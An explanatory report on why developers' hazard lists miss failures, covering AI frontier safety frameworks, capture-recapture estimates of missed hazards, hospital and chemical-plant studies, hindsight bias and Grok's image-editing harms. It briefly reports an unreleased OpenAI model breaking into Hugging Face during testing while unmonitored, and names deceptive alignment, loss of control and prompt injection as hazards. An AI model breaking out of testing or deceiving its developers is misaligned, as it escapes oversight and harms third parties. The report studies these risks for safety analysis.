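# Why developers' hazard lists miss failures outsiders find obvious

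## What is a hazard list, and in what ways can it miss a failure?

A hazard list is a written record of what a system's developers think could go wrong with it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have kept such lists for decades. Software and AI companies keep them too, under names such as hazard log, risk register or threat model. Developers usually write the list before release, and afterward users, critics or accident investigators sometimes point to a failure missing from it and say that anyone could have seen it coming.

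Outsiders who call a failure obvious may be right, but they may also know something the developers didn't, since a failure tends to seem more foreseeable once it has happened. Researchers in psychology, safety engineering and computer security have studied how much hazard lists leave out, why people who know a system well overlook its failures, and whether some well-known remedies help. These researchers use words like "hazard" and "risk" in different senses, so this section begins by defining them.

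### Terms

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances. *Harm* is injury to people, damage to property or the environment, or any other loss that stakeholders would not accept. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analyses an AI agent that handles code inside an AI company. One hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company, and the harm would be the loss of the company's intellectual property. If the data go to an address that nobody reads, the hazard has occurred without the harm.

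*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a broader engineering definition, in which a hazard is any potential source of harm and *risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The narrower definition is useful because developers can change the states their own system gets into but can do little about thieves or bad weather.

An *insider* helps build the system or answers for its success, and an *outsider* does neither. A contractor who writes the code is an insider despite not being an employee. An auditor is an outsider even if the developer pays for the audit, although an auditor with no other clients is a borderline case. An *anticipation failure* is a failure that the developers could have foreseen but either left off the hazard list or listed and wrongly dismissed. It is hardest to show that they could have foreseen it.

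Developers can use several methods to build or test a hazard list. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the parts or steps of a design and record how each can fail and how severe, likely and detectable the failure would be. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts model who controls what, then identify when each control action would be unsafe. In a premortem, a team assumes its plan has already failed and writes down why. In red teaming, people attack a system, or try to make it misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

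### How AI developers identify hazards now

AI developers spread their hazard lists over several documents. A *model card* is a short description, published with a model, of its intended uses and known limits. A *system card* is usually longer and reports the dangerous abilities the developer tested for and the safeguards it added. Both describe a model at one moment. Companies also publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which are standing policies on how they will find and handle catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Companies do not always publish what their frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

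The frameworks list few hazards, and the hazards are largely the same. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and, under a single heading, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research and development.

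The lists are short partly because the companies set strict criteria for inclusion. OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk in terms of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The company's older *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, adds further criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger counts under that policy only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Most of these criteria concern the danger itself, but measurability depends on the available tests, so a real hazard can fail that criterion because nobody has yet worked out how to measure it. OpenAI does keep a second group of "Research Categories" for dangers it understands less well.

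Critics should also allow for the fact that the frameworks are deliberately narrow. Google and Anthropic both leave less extreme risks to other company policies, so a hazard missing from a framework may well be in a product team's records, where outsiders cannot see it.

To decide what goes on its list, Google says it draws on internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research. OpenAI uses internal research and comments from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and governments. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report, which is due every three to six months and covers the risks of the company's deployed models. Colleagues look for gaps in it, trusted outsiders usually comment, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Mylius reviewed the frameworks of four developers in 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops with experts,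 internal discussion and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. The newer texts have changed little in this respect. OpenAI now refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but its section on identification lists sources of advice and names no method.

A hazard list can come from hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorm that teams hold early in a project. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how participants list hazards along with the events that might trigger them, the likely consequences and the controls already in place. The paper also notes that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. That leaves less room for hazards that come from where someone installs the model and what they connect it to.

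Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On identifying risks, the median score was 16%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four risk domains, mostly without explaining why they had picked those and left out others. On processes for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, every company scored between 0 and 10%. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to run a continual process for finding such "unknown-unknowns".

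The scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and the researchers graded published commitments. A company with good practices but little documentation would score badly. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of company ratings from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models to its framework, and Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks. Google now also commits to keep assessing whether other risk domains exist, but it does not set out a procedure for doing so.

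Some developers go on to build a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. British regulators introduced the practice for nuclear power in 1965. Google plans one for any model that reaches a critical capability level, the point where it thinks the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. By then the company has already chosen its risk domains and scenarios, so a safety case can deal thoroughly with every hazard on the list and still fail because of one that is not on it.

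Feakins and colleagues find it unclear which hazards a frontier safety case should cover and who gets to decide. One influential proposal for AI safety cases counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, the well-known hazard that developers give a system a goal that differs from what they meant, would then count only if the expected damage reached billions of dollars. Sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, could do psychological harm but would also be excluded. They also object that many of these safety cases rest on the developer having found no problem at the time of release, whereas an aircraft maker would have to justify its design decisions from the beginning.

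Their critique is conceptual, and they do not show a frontier safety case that missed a hazard and led to harm. But their worked example, offered only as an illustration, shows how much a safety case depends on its hazard list. The argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe rests on controlling two hazardous events: CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that merely appears to share its developers' aims). Someone could accept every step and still ask whether the list omits a third. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) at least makes the assumption of an adequate list explicit. One of the eight numbered claims in its misalignment assessment is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which critics can challenge directly.

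### Three ways to miss a failure

A failure can slip past a hazard list in three ways:

- *Not imagined*: nobody thought of it.
- *Not passed on*: somebody thought of it, but it never reached the list or the people making the decision.
- *Discounted*: it was on the list, and the developers judged it too unlikely or too minor to act on.

This working division was made for this report and does not come from the safety literature. It helps in judging remedies such as premortems, structured hazard analysis and outside review by which of the three ways of missing a failure each addresses. An exercise that helps a team imagine more failures is of little help if a manager has already received the warning, and a better reporting channel does not help if nobody has thought of the failure. Real cases can involve more than one of the three. For example, an engineer may privately discount a problem as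 too small to mention and so not report it. Such a case is best classified by where the information stopped.

Outsiders find it hard to tell the three apart, because a list doesn't show why a risk is missing from it. Unusually, the AI company Cohere says explicitly that it leaves radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks out of its framework because research into their likelihood is still immature. Critics can therefore see that Cohere discounted these risks, and can dispute its reason. When a company gives no reason, as is common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, outsiders can't know whether its staff considered the missing risk or never thought of it.

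A recent incident at OpenAI looks like discounting. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI already tracked cybersecurity as a category, so it had named the danger in general terms and then judged it too small in this instance. Pachocki's explanation leaves open whether anyone had written down the specific path, in which a model under test gets out and attacks a third party.

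### An invented example: the refund agent

Actual hazard lists are long and mostly confidential, so a small invented one will be useful. Suppose that an online shop builds a customer-service AI agent. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds without asking a human. Before launch, its builders spend an afternoon on what could go wrong and write down six items:

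1. The agent refunds an order that the shop's policy does not cover, such as one past the return deadline.
2. The agent refunds the wrong amount.
3. The agent shows one customer another customer's order or address.
4. The agent invents a policy and promises something that the shop does not offer.
5. A customer writes a message that tricks the agent into ignoring its instructions.
6. The agent answers a customer rudely.

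It is a respectable list, and plenty of real teams would launch on it. Three failures are missing.

The first kind of missed failure is one that nobody imagined. A customer disputes a charge with the bank and, before the bank decides, also asks the shop's agent for a refund. The agent can look up orders but can't see bank disputes, so it issues the refund. Then the bank reverses the charge, and the shop has paid twice. The finance staff handle disputes every week and the builders know what the agent can see, but nobody has put the two facts together.

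A support worker did notice the next failure during the trial run. The agent would send a refund, as store credit, to a new email address for anyone who quoted the order number, which the shop prints on the outside of every parcel. The support worker told the shift manager, who agreed that it looked bad and meant to raise it, but the builders never heard about it.

The last failure was the seventh item on an early draft of the list. The agent accepts false claims that an article arrived broken, because it does not ask for a photograph when the article costs less than $20. The builders estimated that a false claim would cost the shop about $12, so they rated the item as minor and removed it. Their estimate was sound for a single dishonest customer, but they had not considered what would happen if somebody described the trick on a bargain-hunters' forum and 4,000 people tried it over a weekend,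 which would cost the shop $48,000.

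## How much do hazard lists miss?

Nobody can directly count the hazards missing from a list, since that would take a complete list to compare it with. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to know how complete their analysis of a new unit at a Danish chemical plant was. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (1982), they noted that completeness could mean either the share of potential sources of risk that analysts find or the share of the actual risk, measured as expected loss, that those sources account for. If a list contains 49 of a system's 50 hazards, and the missing one accounts for half of the expected loss, the list covers 98% of the hazards but only 50% of the risk.

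Researchers can still estimate how much a hazard list misses. If two teams analyse the same system separately, the overlap between their lists gives some idea of how much both have missed. Once a system has been running for a while, researchers can also check its failures against the list.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. Later, the biologist catches 80 fish and finds tags on 20 of them, or a quarter. If the tagged fish have mixed with the rest, they should also make up about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, so the lake holds about 400.

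With hazards, one team's list stands for the tagged fish and the other team's list for the second catch. If the teams list N1 and N2 hazards, and N12 hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = N1 × N2 / N12

The builders of the online shop's refund agent listed six hazards. If a second group had independently listed eight, including four of the same ones, the estimated total would be 6 × 8 / 4 = 12. The two lists would contain ten different hazards, so there should be about two more that neither group thought of, though the formula doesn't identify them.

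Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on a real purchase by the British Ministry of Defence. Two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform. Each analysed the hazards of its own proposed system, using the same user requirement and safety standard. An independent safety auditor compared the two hazard logs halfway through this phase. A second auditor, who did not see the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

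| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional extras | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without the extras | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

With the extras included, the contractors had found about 55% and 48% of the hazards at the midpoint, and about 85% and 87% by the end. Caseley and colleagues think the increase may reflect a maturing analysis, and suggest that finding about 85% early in a project may be a reasonable result.

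But some of the improvement comes from changes in what the auditors were counting. The higher midpoint figures include hazards from proposed enhancements that the Ministry later abandoned. Even without those hazards, the estimated total fell from 67.5 to about 47, and the number of hazards listed by at least one contractor fell from 56 to 46. Better analysis can't reduce the number of hazards a system had all along, so the contractors may have changed their designs, or merged or dropped entries, and the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard.

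It is often hard to tell whether two entries describe the same hazard. One contractor listed "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". The auditors could match these, but the second wording might also cover noise that reveals a position to an enemy. One contractor had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other had just "Human error". An auditor could reasonably count that as one match or three. Such decisions affect the estimate a good deal. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55.

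Some hazards appeared in only one contractor's log. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. Both teams had experienced safety engineers and spent almost the same time on three closely related tasks (344 and 350 hours). Caseley and colleagues remark that it would be easy to criticise both teams for missing what look like obvious hazards. Each omission looks obvious to someone who has the other team's list.

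The contractors also disagreed about hazards they had both found. By the end they shared 35 hazards and gave 23 of them the same severity. Their ratings were one grade apart on seven and two grades apart on three. On the other two, one contractor chose negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, two teams can list the same hazard when only one of them considers it worth acting on.

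### When both teams miss the same things

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, which describes software for such estimates, lists four assumptions behind the formula: the population stays the same, the tags stay on and remain recognisable, the two samples are independent, and every member has the same chance of capture. With hazard lists, a design change can break the first assumption, and ambiguous wording can break the second. The last two assumptions are a bigger problem because some hazards are much easier to think of than others.

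Suppose a system has 100 hazards, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding any given easy hazard and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team lists 45 easy hazards and 5 hard ones, 50 in all. Both teams find a given easy hazard 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a given hard one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so their lists have about 41 hazards in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 hazards.

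The real total is 100. The two teams have found 59 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that they have missed only two, when they have missed 41. They couldn't detect this error from their lists. Each team sees that the other has found most of the hazards on its list, which looks like a sign of thorough work.

The teams in this example never talk to each other or copy each other's work. They merely find the same things easy. If *p* is the chance that a team finds a given hazard, and both teams have the same chances, the formula gives on average about

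N × (mean of *p*)² / (mean of *p*²)

Here the mean of *p* is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. The mean of *p*² is 0.41, so the estimate is 0.25 / 0.41, or 61%, of the true total. The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so unequal difficulty always lowers this estimate. The error grows as the difference in difficulty between hard and easy hazards increases.

*Correlated misses* are hazards that two reviewers both overlook more often than chance would predict. Shared training, checklists and information can all produce them. The formula can also overestimate the total if the teams have complementary strengths. Suppose one team finds 90% of the electrical hazards and 10% of the human ones, and the other does the reverse. With 50 hazards of each kind, each team lists 50, but only about nine are on both lists, so the formula estimates 278 hazards when there are 100. A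 low overlap may therefore mean that the teams know different things, rather than that many hazards remain.

Researchers have mostly worried about estimates that are too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam note that software work does not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the faults that remain. They propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, also studying software inspections, recommend models in which some defects are easier to detect than others. Another remedy is to use more lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that counted cases of disease from overlapping records, recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't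 tell from two alone whether the sources depend on each other.

Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that if one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds 20 of the same 30, the formula makes the first team's list look complete, even though the second team may have done a cursory job and found only the easy ones. Their own two contractors both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so the final estimate of 47 hazards is probably best read as a minimum, and the finding rates of 85% and 87% as maximums.

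### Checking lists against real failures

Accidents can reveal hazards that every analyst missed. The Finnish safety researcher Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, used them in this way when he evaluated HAZOP and another method, work safety analysis. His measures, as Caseley and colleagues set them out, are:

- *Reliability*: of all the hazards that anyone in the experiment found, the share that one person or team found.
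- *Coverage*: of all the hazards that anyone found and that fall within a method's scope, the share that the method found.
- *Validity*: of all the hazards that appear in accident reports, the share that the method found.

Reliability and coverage leave out hazards that nobody in the experiment found, so they tend to overstate how well analysts do. Caseley and colleagues report that analysts using HAZOP found 89% of the hazards identified by any method (coverage), but 71% of those in accident reports (validity). Such a gap would be expected if different methods miss the same hazards, although part of it may come from accidents outside HAZOP's scope.

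Averages can also hide large differences. In one of Suokas's cases, the analysis missed over 40% of the hazards in one part of the system. In another, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Agreement between analysts reached 100% in one of three HAZOP studies, but dropped as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the constant weaknesses that make an accident more likely.

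Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged that four common methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified 55% of the contributing causes overall. The figure was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and only 33% for causes in management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreading of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

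These are estimates of what the methods would have found, because nobody had run all four on the plants before the accidents. The people making the estimates also knew what had gone wrong, which may have made the causes seem easier to find than they would have been beforehand. If so, 55% is too high. Suokas and Pyy also expected analysts to cover management causes mainly in general terms. An entry such as "poor communication" could fit almost any accident afterward without helping anyone prevent a particular one.

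A later study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), used lists that staff in an English hospital trust had actually made. In 2009 the researchers recruited two teams, one from each of two hospitals in the trust. Each team separately carried out an FMEA on how its staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams included people from several professions, and a researcher who shadowed ward staff confirmed that the teams had described the main steps correctly.

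Each team listed about 50 possible failures. Only 17 appeared on both lists, according to *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), which summarises the researchers' earlier comparison. The teams disagreed on which five mattered most, and although one team named 21 causes and the other 32, they shared only 10. The capture-recapture formula would give a total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which at least one team had listed 83. The estimate is rough because practice may have differed between the hospitals, but on this evidence a second hospital team would have changed the list far more than a second defence contractor did by the end of its project.

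Shebl and colleagues then searched the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009 and found 22 incidents within the scope of the two analyses. Thirteen were of types that the teams had foreseen. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, where a patient did not get the drug, and two were wrong routes on the drug chart. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most common kind of failure in the records.

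The teams had therefore missed only two types of failure that appeared in the reports, but those two types accounted for 41% of the incidents. Taylor and colleagues had noticed the same difference between counting hazards and measuring risk. The omitted doses were an especially serious correlated miss because both teams overlooked this common failure, even though their disagreement about most entries might suggest that they were thinking independently.

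The incidents came from a period that ended in January 2009, so the trust already had nearly all of them on file when the teams met. The teams relied on their own experience and left out failures that colleagues had been reporting for up to three years. The study therefore doesn't show that the teams failed to predict something new. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams also use audits and incident databases when they make such lists.

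With only 22 incidents, the share that the teams foresaw is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 39% to 77%). The incidents are also a small and probably unrepresentative part of what went wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found, and another in which spontaneous reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. An omitted dose may be easier to notice, or less embarrassing to report, than a wrong calculation. The researchers also asked 56 other staff to review the lists, but only three consultants replied. One named further omissions, including checks for allergies and a record of the patient's weight and age.

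Taylor and colleagues followed their distillation unit closely enough to see how individual hazards had been missed. The team had analysed the design with HAZOP, with a separate study of operators' errors and with a checklist based on some 2,000 accidents. Twenty problems came up during the final checks and start-up. Most were the usual troubles of a new plant, such as leaking flanges, and the team considered the start-up a smooth one. But one was much more serious, because a single fault in the control system could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol, which is poisonous and highly flammable.

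When the team reviewed its notes, it found that it had already identified this problem in general terms. The note was ambiguous, and the designers had made some safety changes that dealt with part of the problem, so nobody had solved it completely. The team had also considered that the product might freeze and block the condenser, but had judged this unlikely to be serious because the cooling water should have been warm enough, though it was sometimes colder than expected. Nobody had foreseen that some drain taps would shoot hot water onto a neighbouring pipe and splash the operator, since design drawings rarely show that much detail. A single percentage for completeness would hide the differences at this one plant between a warning that nobody fully followed up, a hazard that the team had discounted and one that nobody had imagined.

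### AI model cards and recorded incidents

AI developers seldom publish hazard lists detailed enough for this kind of check. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) made a rougher comparison using model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face. They collected 461,181 cards in July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks, limitations or something similar, compared with 17% in a 2022 collection. Of the 2024 sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and about 85% had no real information about risk, mostly because the developer had left the site's template unfilled.

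Rao and colleagues suspect that the share fell because many newer models are adaptations of existing ones, and their developers reuse the original text. Reusing it is partly reasonable, since an adapted model inherits many of the original's faults, but the copied text can't cover hazards introduced by the adaptation.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and sort them into seven categories. They compared these with 967 risks in the MIT Risk Repository, which gathers risks from 43 published frameworks, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The figures for five of the categories were:

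| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' mentions were in the other two categories. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of mentions and 27% of incidents, while technical failures and limitations made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. These two categories cover about half of the recorded incidents, so developers were writing about things that do go wrong. They also described these problems in much more detail than the researchers did, with entries on particular datasets or on texts longer than 128 tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model processes).

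The largest gap was in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Developers mostly described how a model behaves when they test it, but a scam also involves a criminal and a victim. One model card for a video generator listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. The entry covers the ability a scammer would use but not its use in a scam, so it is hard to say whether the developer had foreseen the scam. An auditor trying to match hazards would face the same difficulty here as with "Human error" in the defence contractor's log.

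On misinformation, overreliance, and social, economic and environmental harm, the developers' share was closer than the outside researchers' to the share of incidents. On all of these except misinformation, the researchers' shares were several times higher than the share of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend the researchers here, arguing that such harms build up slowly and may not have reached the news yet. They may be right, but then we can't tell from the incident figures which group has the better sense of the risks.

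These percentages are shares of mentions or incidents, so they don't measure how often developers missed a hazard. If every developer listed 25 risks and one of them was fraud, fraud would make up 4% of mentions even though no developer had missed it. Developers could also match the incident shares exactly and still have foreseen none of the incidents. Because the shares in each column add up to 100%, developers who write at length about bias lower their share for fraud, even if they have described fraud well.

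A model card is also much less than a full hazard analysis, and the person who uploads a model often has no part in the products others later build with it. The cards date from July 2024, so they can't show how developers document newer systems. The sorting was also imperfect. When Rao and colleagues tested their method on risks that people had already classified, it matched those classifications 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved malicious use and misinformation, and a political deepfake could reasonably go under either.

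The incident database has its own bias, because it relies on news reports that contributors submit and volunteer editors review. Journalists are more likely to cover a deepfake of a politician than a clerk who gradually stops checking a program's answers. The database also doesn't record how often people use each system without trouble, so one kind of incident may be frequent only because the product involved is popular. To find out how often developers miss a hazard, researchers would need to compare individual incidents with what each system's developers had written down before release.

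## Were the missed failures really obvious beforehand?

Developers who missed a failure can reply that it looks obvious only because it has now happened. Psychologists have good evidence that knowing an outcome changes people's judgments in this way. The reply also matters in law, because courts and regulators ask what a company could have foreseen, as California does in its lawsuit over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Another difficulty is that, with so many people commenting on AI products, someone has probably predicted almost any failure, and hardly anyone remembers the predictions that were wrong.

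### How much hindsight distorts judgment

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article) describes three experiments on it with students in Israel. In one, students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing else. Four other groups each also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had occurred, which was false for three of the groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

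Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who didn't know the result and 38% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and the estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds students gave an outcome roughly doubled when they believed it had happened, and tended to rise more for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

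Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who had read that the British won gave the fact that the officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses" a relevance rating of 5.8 out of 7. Students who weren't told the outcome rated it 4.3. Accident investigators who search a developer's files for warning signs could easily make the same mistake.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Another 94 students guessed what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. Critics who try to see a product as its developers saw it before release will probably still overestimate how foreseeable its failures were.

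Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one success, in which Chen and colleagues tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, described so similarly that they may be the same study. In one of these, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The average effect across 95 studies of many kinds is 0.39, so the bias is probably real but moderate.

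Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision more like a developer's. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about whether a city should employ a drawbridge operator in winter. Ice or debris could jam under the lowered bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

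One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery in the first winter. The judge told these jurors to rely on what the city had known when it decided. Among the planners, 24% (6 of 25) wanted the operator, but 57% of the jurors (29 of 51) held the city responsible for not having one. About half of the jurors were also warned about hindsight and asked to imagine how events could have gone differently, but they found against the city almost as often as the rest (56% compared with 58%).

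A trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap between the two groups' judgments. The gap also doesn't show which group judged the risk better. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility of a "foresight bias", in which people underrate events that haven't happened yet.

An outcome can also be evidence about a risk. Suppose the planners think the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, which gives an average estimate of 11%. A flood in the first winter is ten times as likely if the chance is 20%, so after one they should be about 91% confident in the 20% figure, and their average estimate should rise to 18%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for failing to consider systematically what outcomes can reveal. Still, the planners could not have justified the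 18% estimate before the flood, because the flood is the evidence for it.

A more basic limitation of these experiments for hazard lists is that participants only had to judge how likely a named outcome was. Fischhoff printed the possible outcomes on the page, and in the drawbridge case a memo from the city's own disaster commission had already named flooding. The results therefore apply mainly to failures that developers thought of but discounted. Hindsight may distort people's judgment even more when they ask whether anyone would have thought of an unlisted failure, because they can't easily forget a possibility once they have seen it.

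### Someone usually predicted it

Suppose that 5,000 people each post one guess about how the online shop's refund agent will go wrong. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting on a particular failure, such as the double refund after a bank dispute. If *p* is that chance and *n* the number of people, the probability that at least one of them names the failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

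or over 99%. On average, five people will name it. After the failure, a journalist can find those five posts and their authors will look prescient. Before launch, the builders would have had to pick the same five out of 5,000.

The calculation assumes that people guess independently. Real commentators read the same news and share some blind spots, so a few failures will surprise everyone. The calculation also leaves out expertise. One of the five may work at a bank and know how disputes go wrong, but readers can't tell from a single correct post whether the person knew or guessed.

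A warning can survive both objections if it meets three conditions:

- *Dated*: it appears in a document from before the event, so nobody has to rely on memory.
- *Specific*: it names the system and the harm, so it would not fit most other outcomes.
- *Countable*: the source's other warnings are on record, so anyone can check how many came true.

A failure may be foreseeable even if no public warning meets these conditions, because some warnings stay inside a company. For example, testers' doubts about an overly flattering version of GPT-4o became public only after its release in 2025. A public warning that meets the conditions is evidence that somebody foresaw the failure, but the developers may never have heard it.

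### Grok's image editing

On 4 August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Ten days later, fifteen American advocacy groups wrote to state attorneys general and federal regulators. In their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), they noted that the tool did not offer the setting for uploaded real photos in a test on 11 August. They warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

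According to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, xAI added photo editing to the Grok account on the social network X on 29 December 2025 and restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January 2026. Users could ask Grok to undress a person in a posted photo, and the result appeared in public. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate a total of just over 3 million, including images of men and children. Some of the people shown may have consented or may not exist, but even a small fraction of these totals would be a very large number of images.

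The warning carried a date and named the right product and harm, but it was less accurate about the details. The groups had expected xAI to open the Spicy setting to uploaded photos, but the company instead let a public account edit photos on request. They had also worried about children mainly as users of the tool, and mentioned sexual images of children only in a footnote about state laws. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of such images at 23,000 or more.

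Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, one of the fifteen groups, remembered the warning as slightly sharper than it was. Aaj TV's *Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes him recalling an August warning about "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised". The letter compares the product to a "nudify" app but doesn't say it was waiting to be weaponised.

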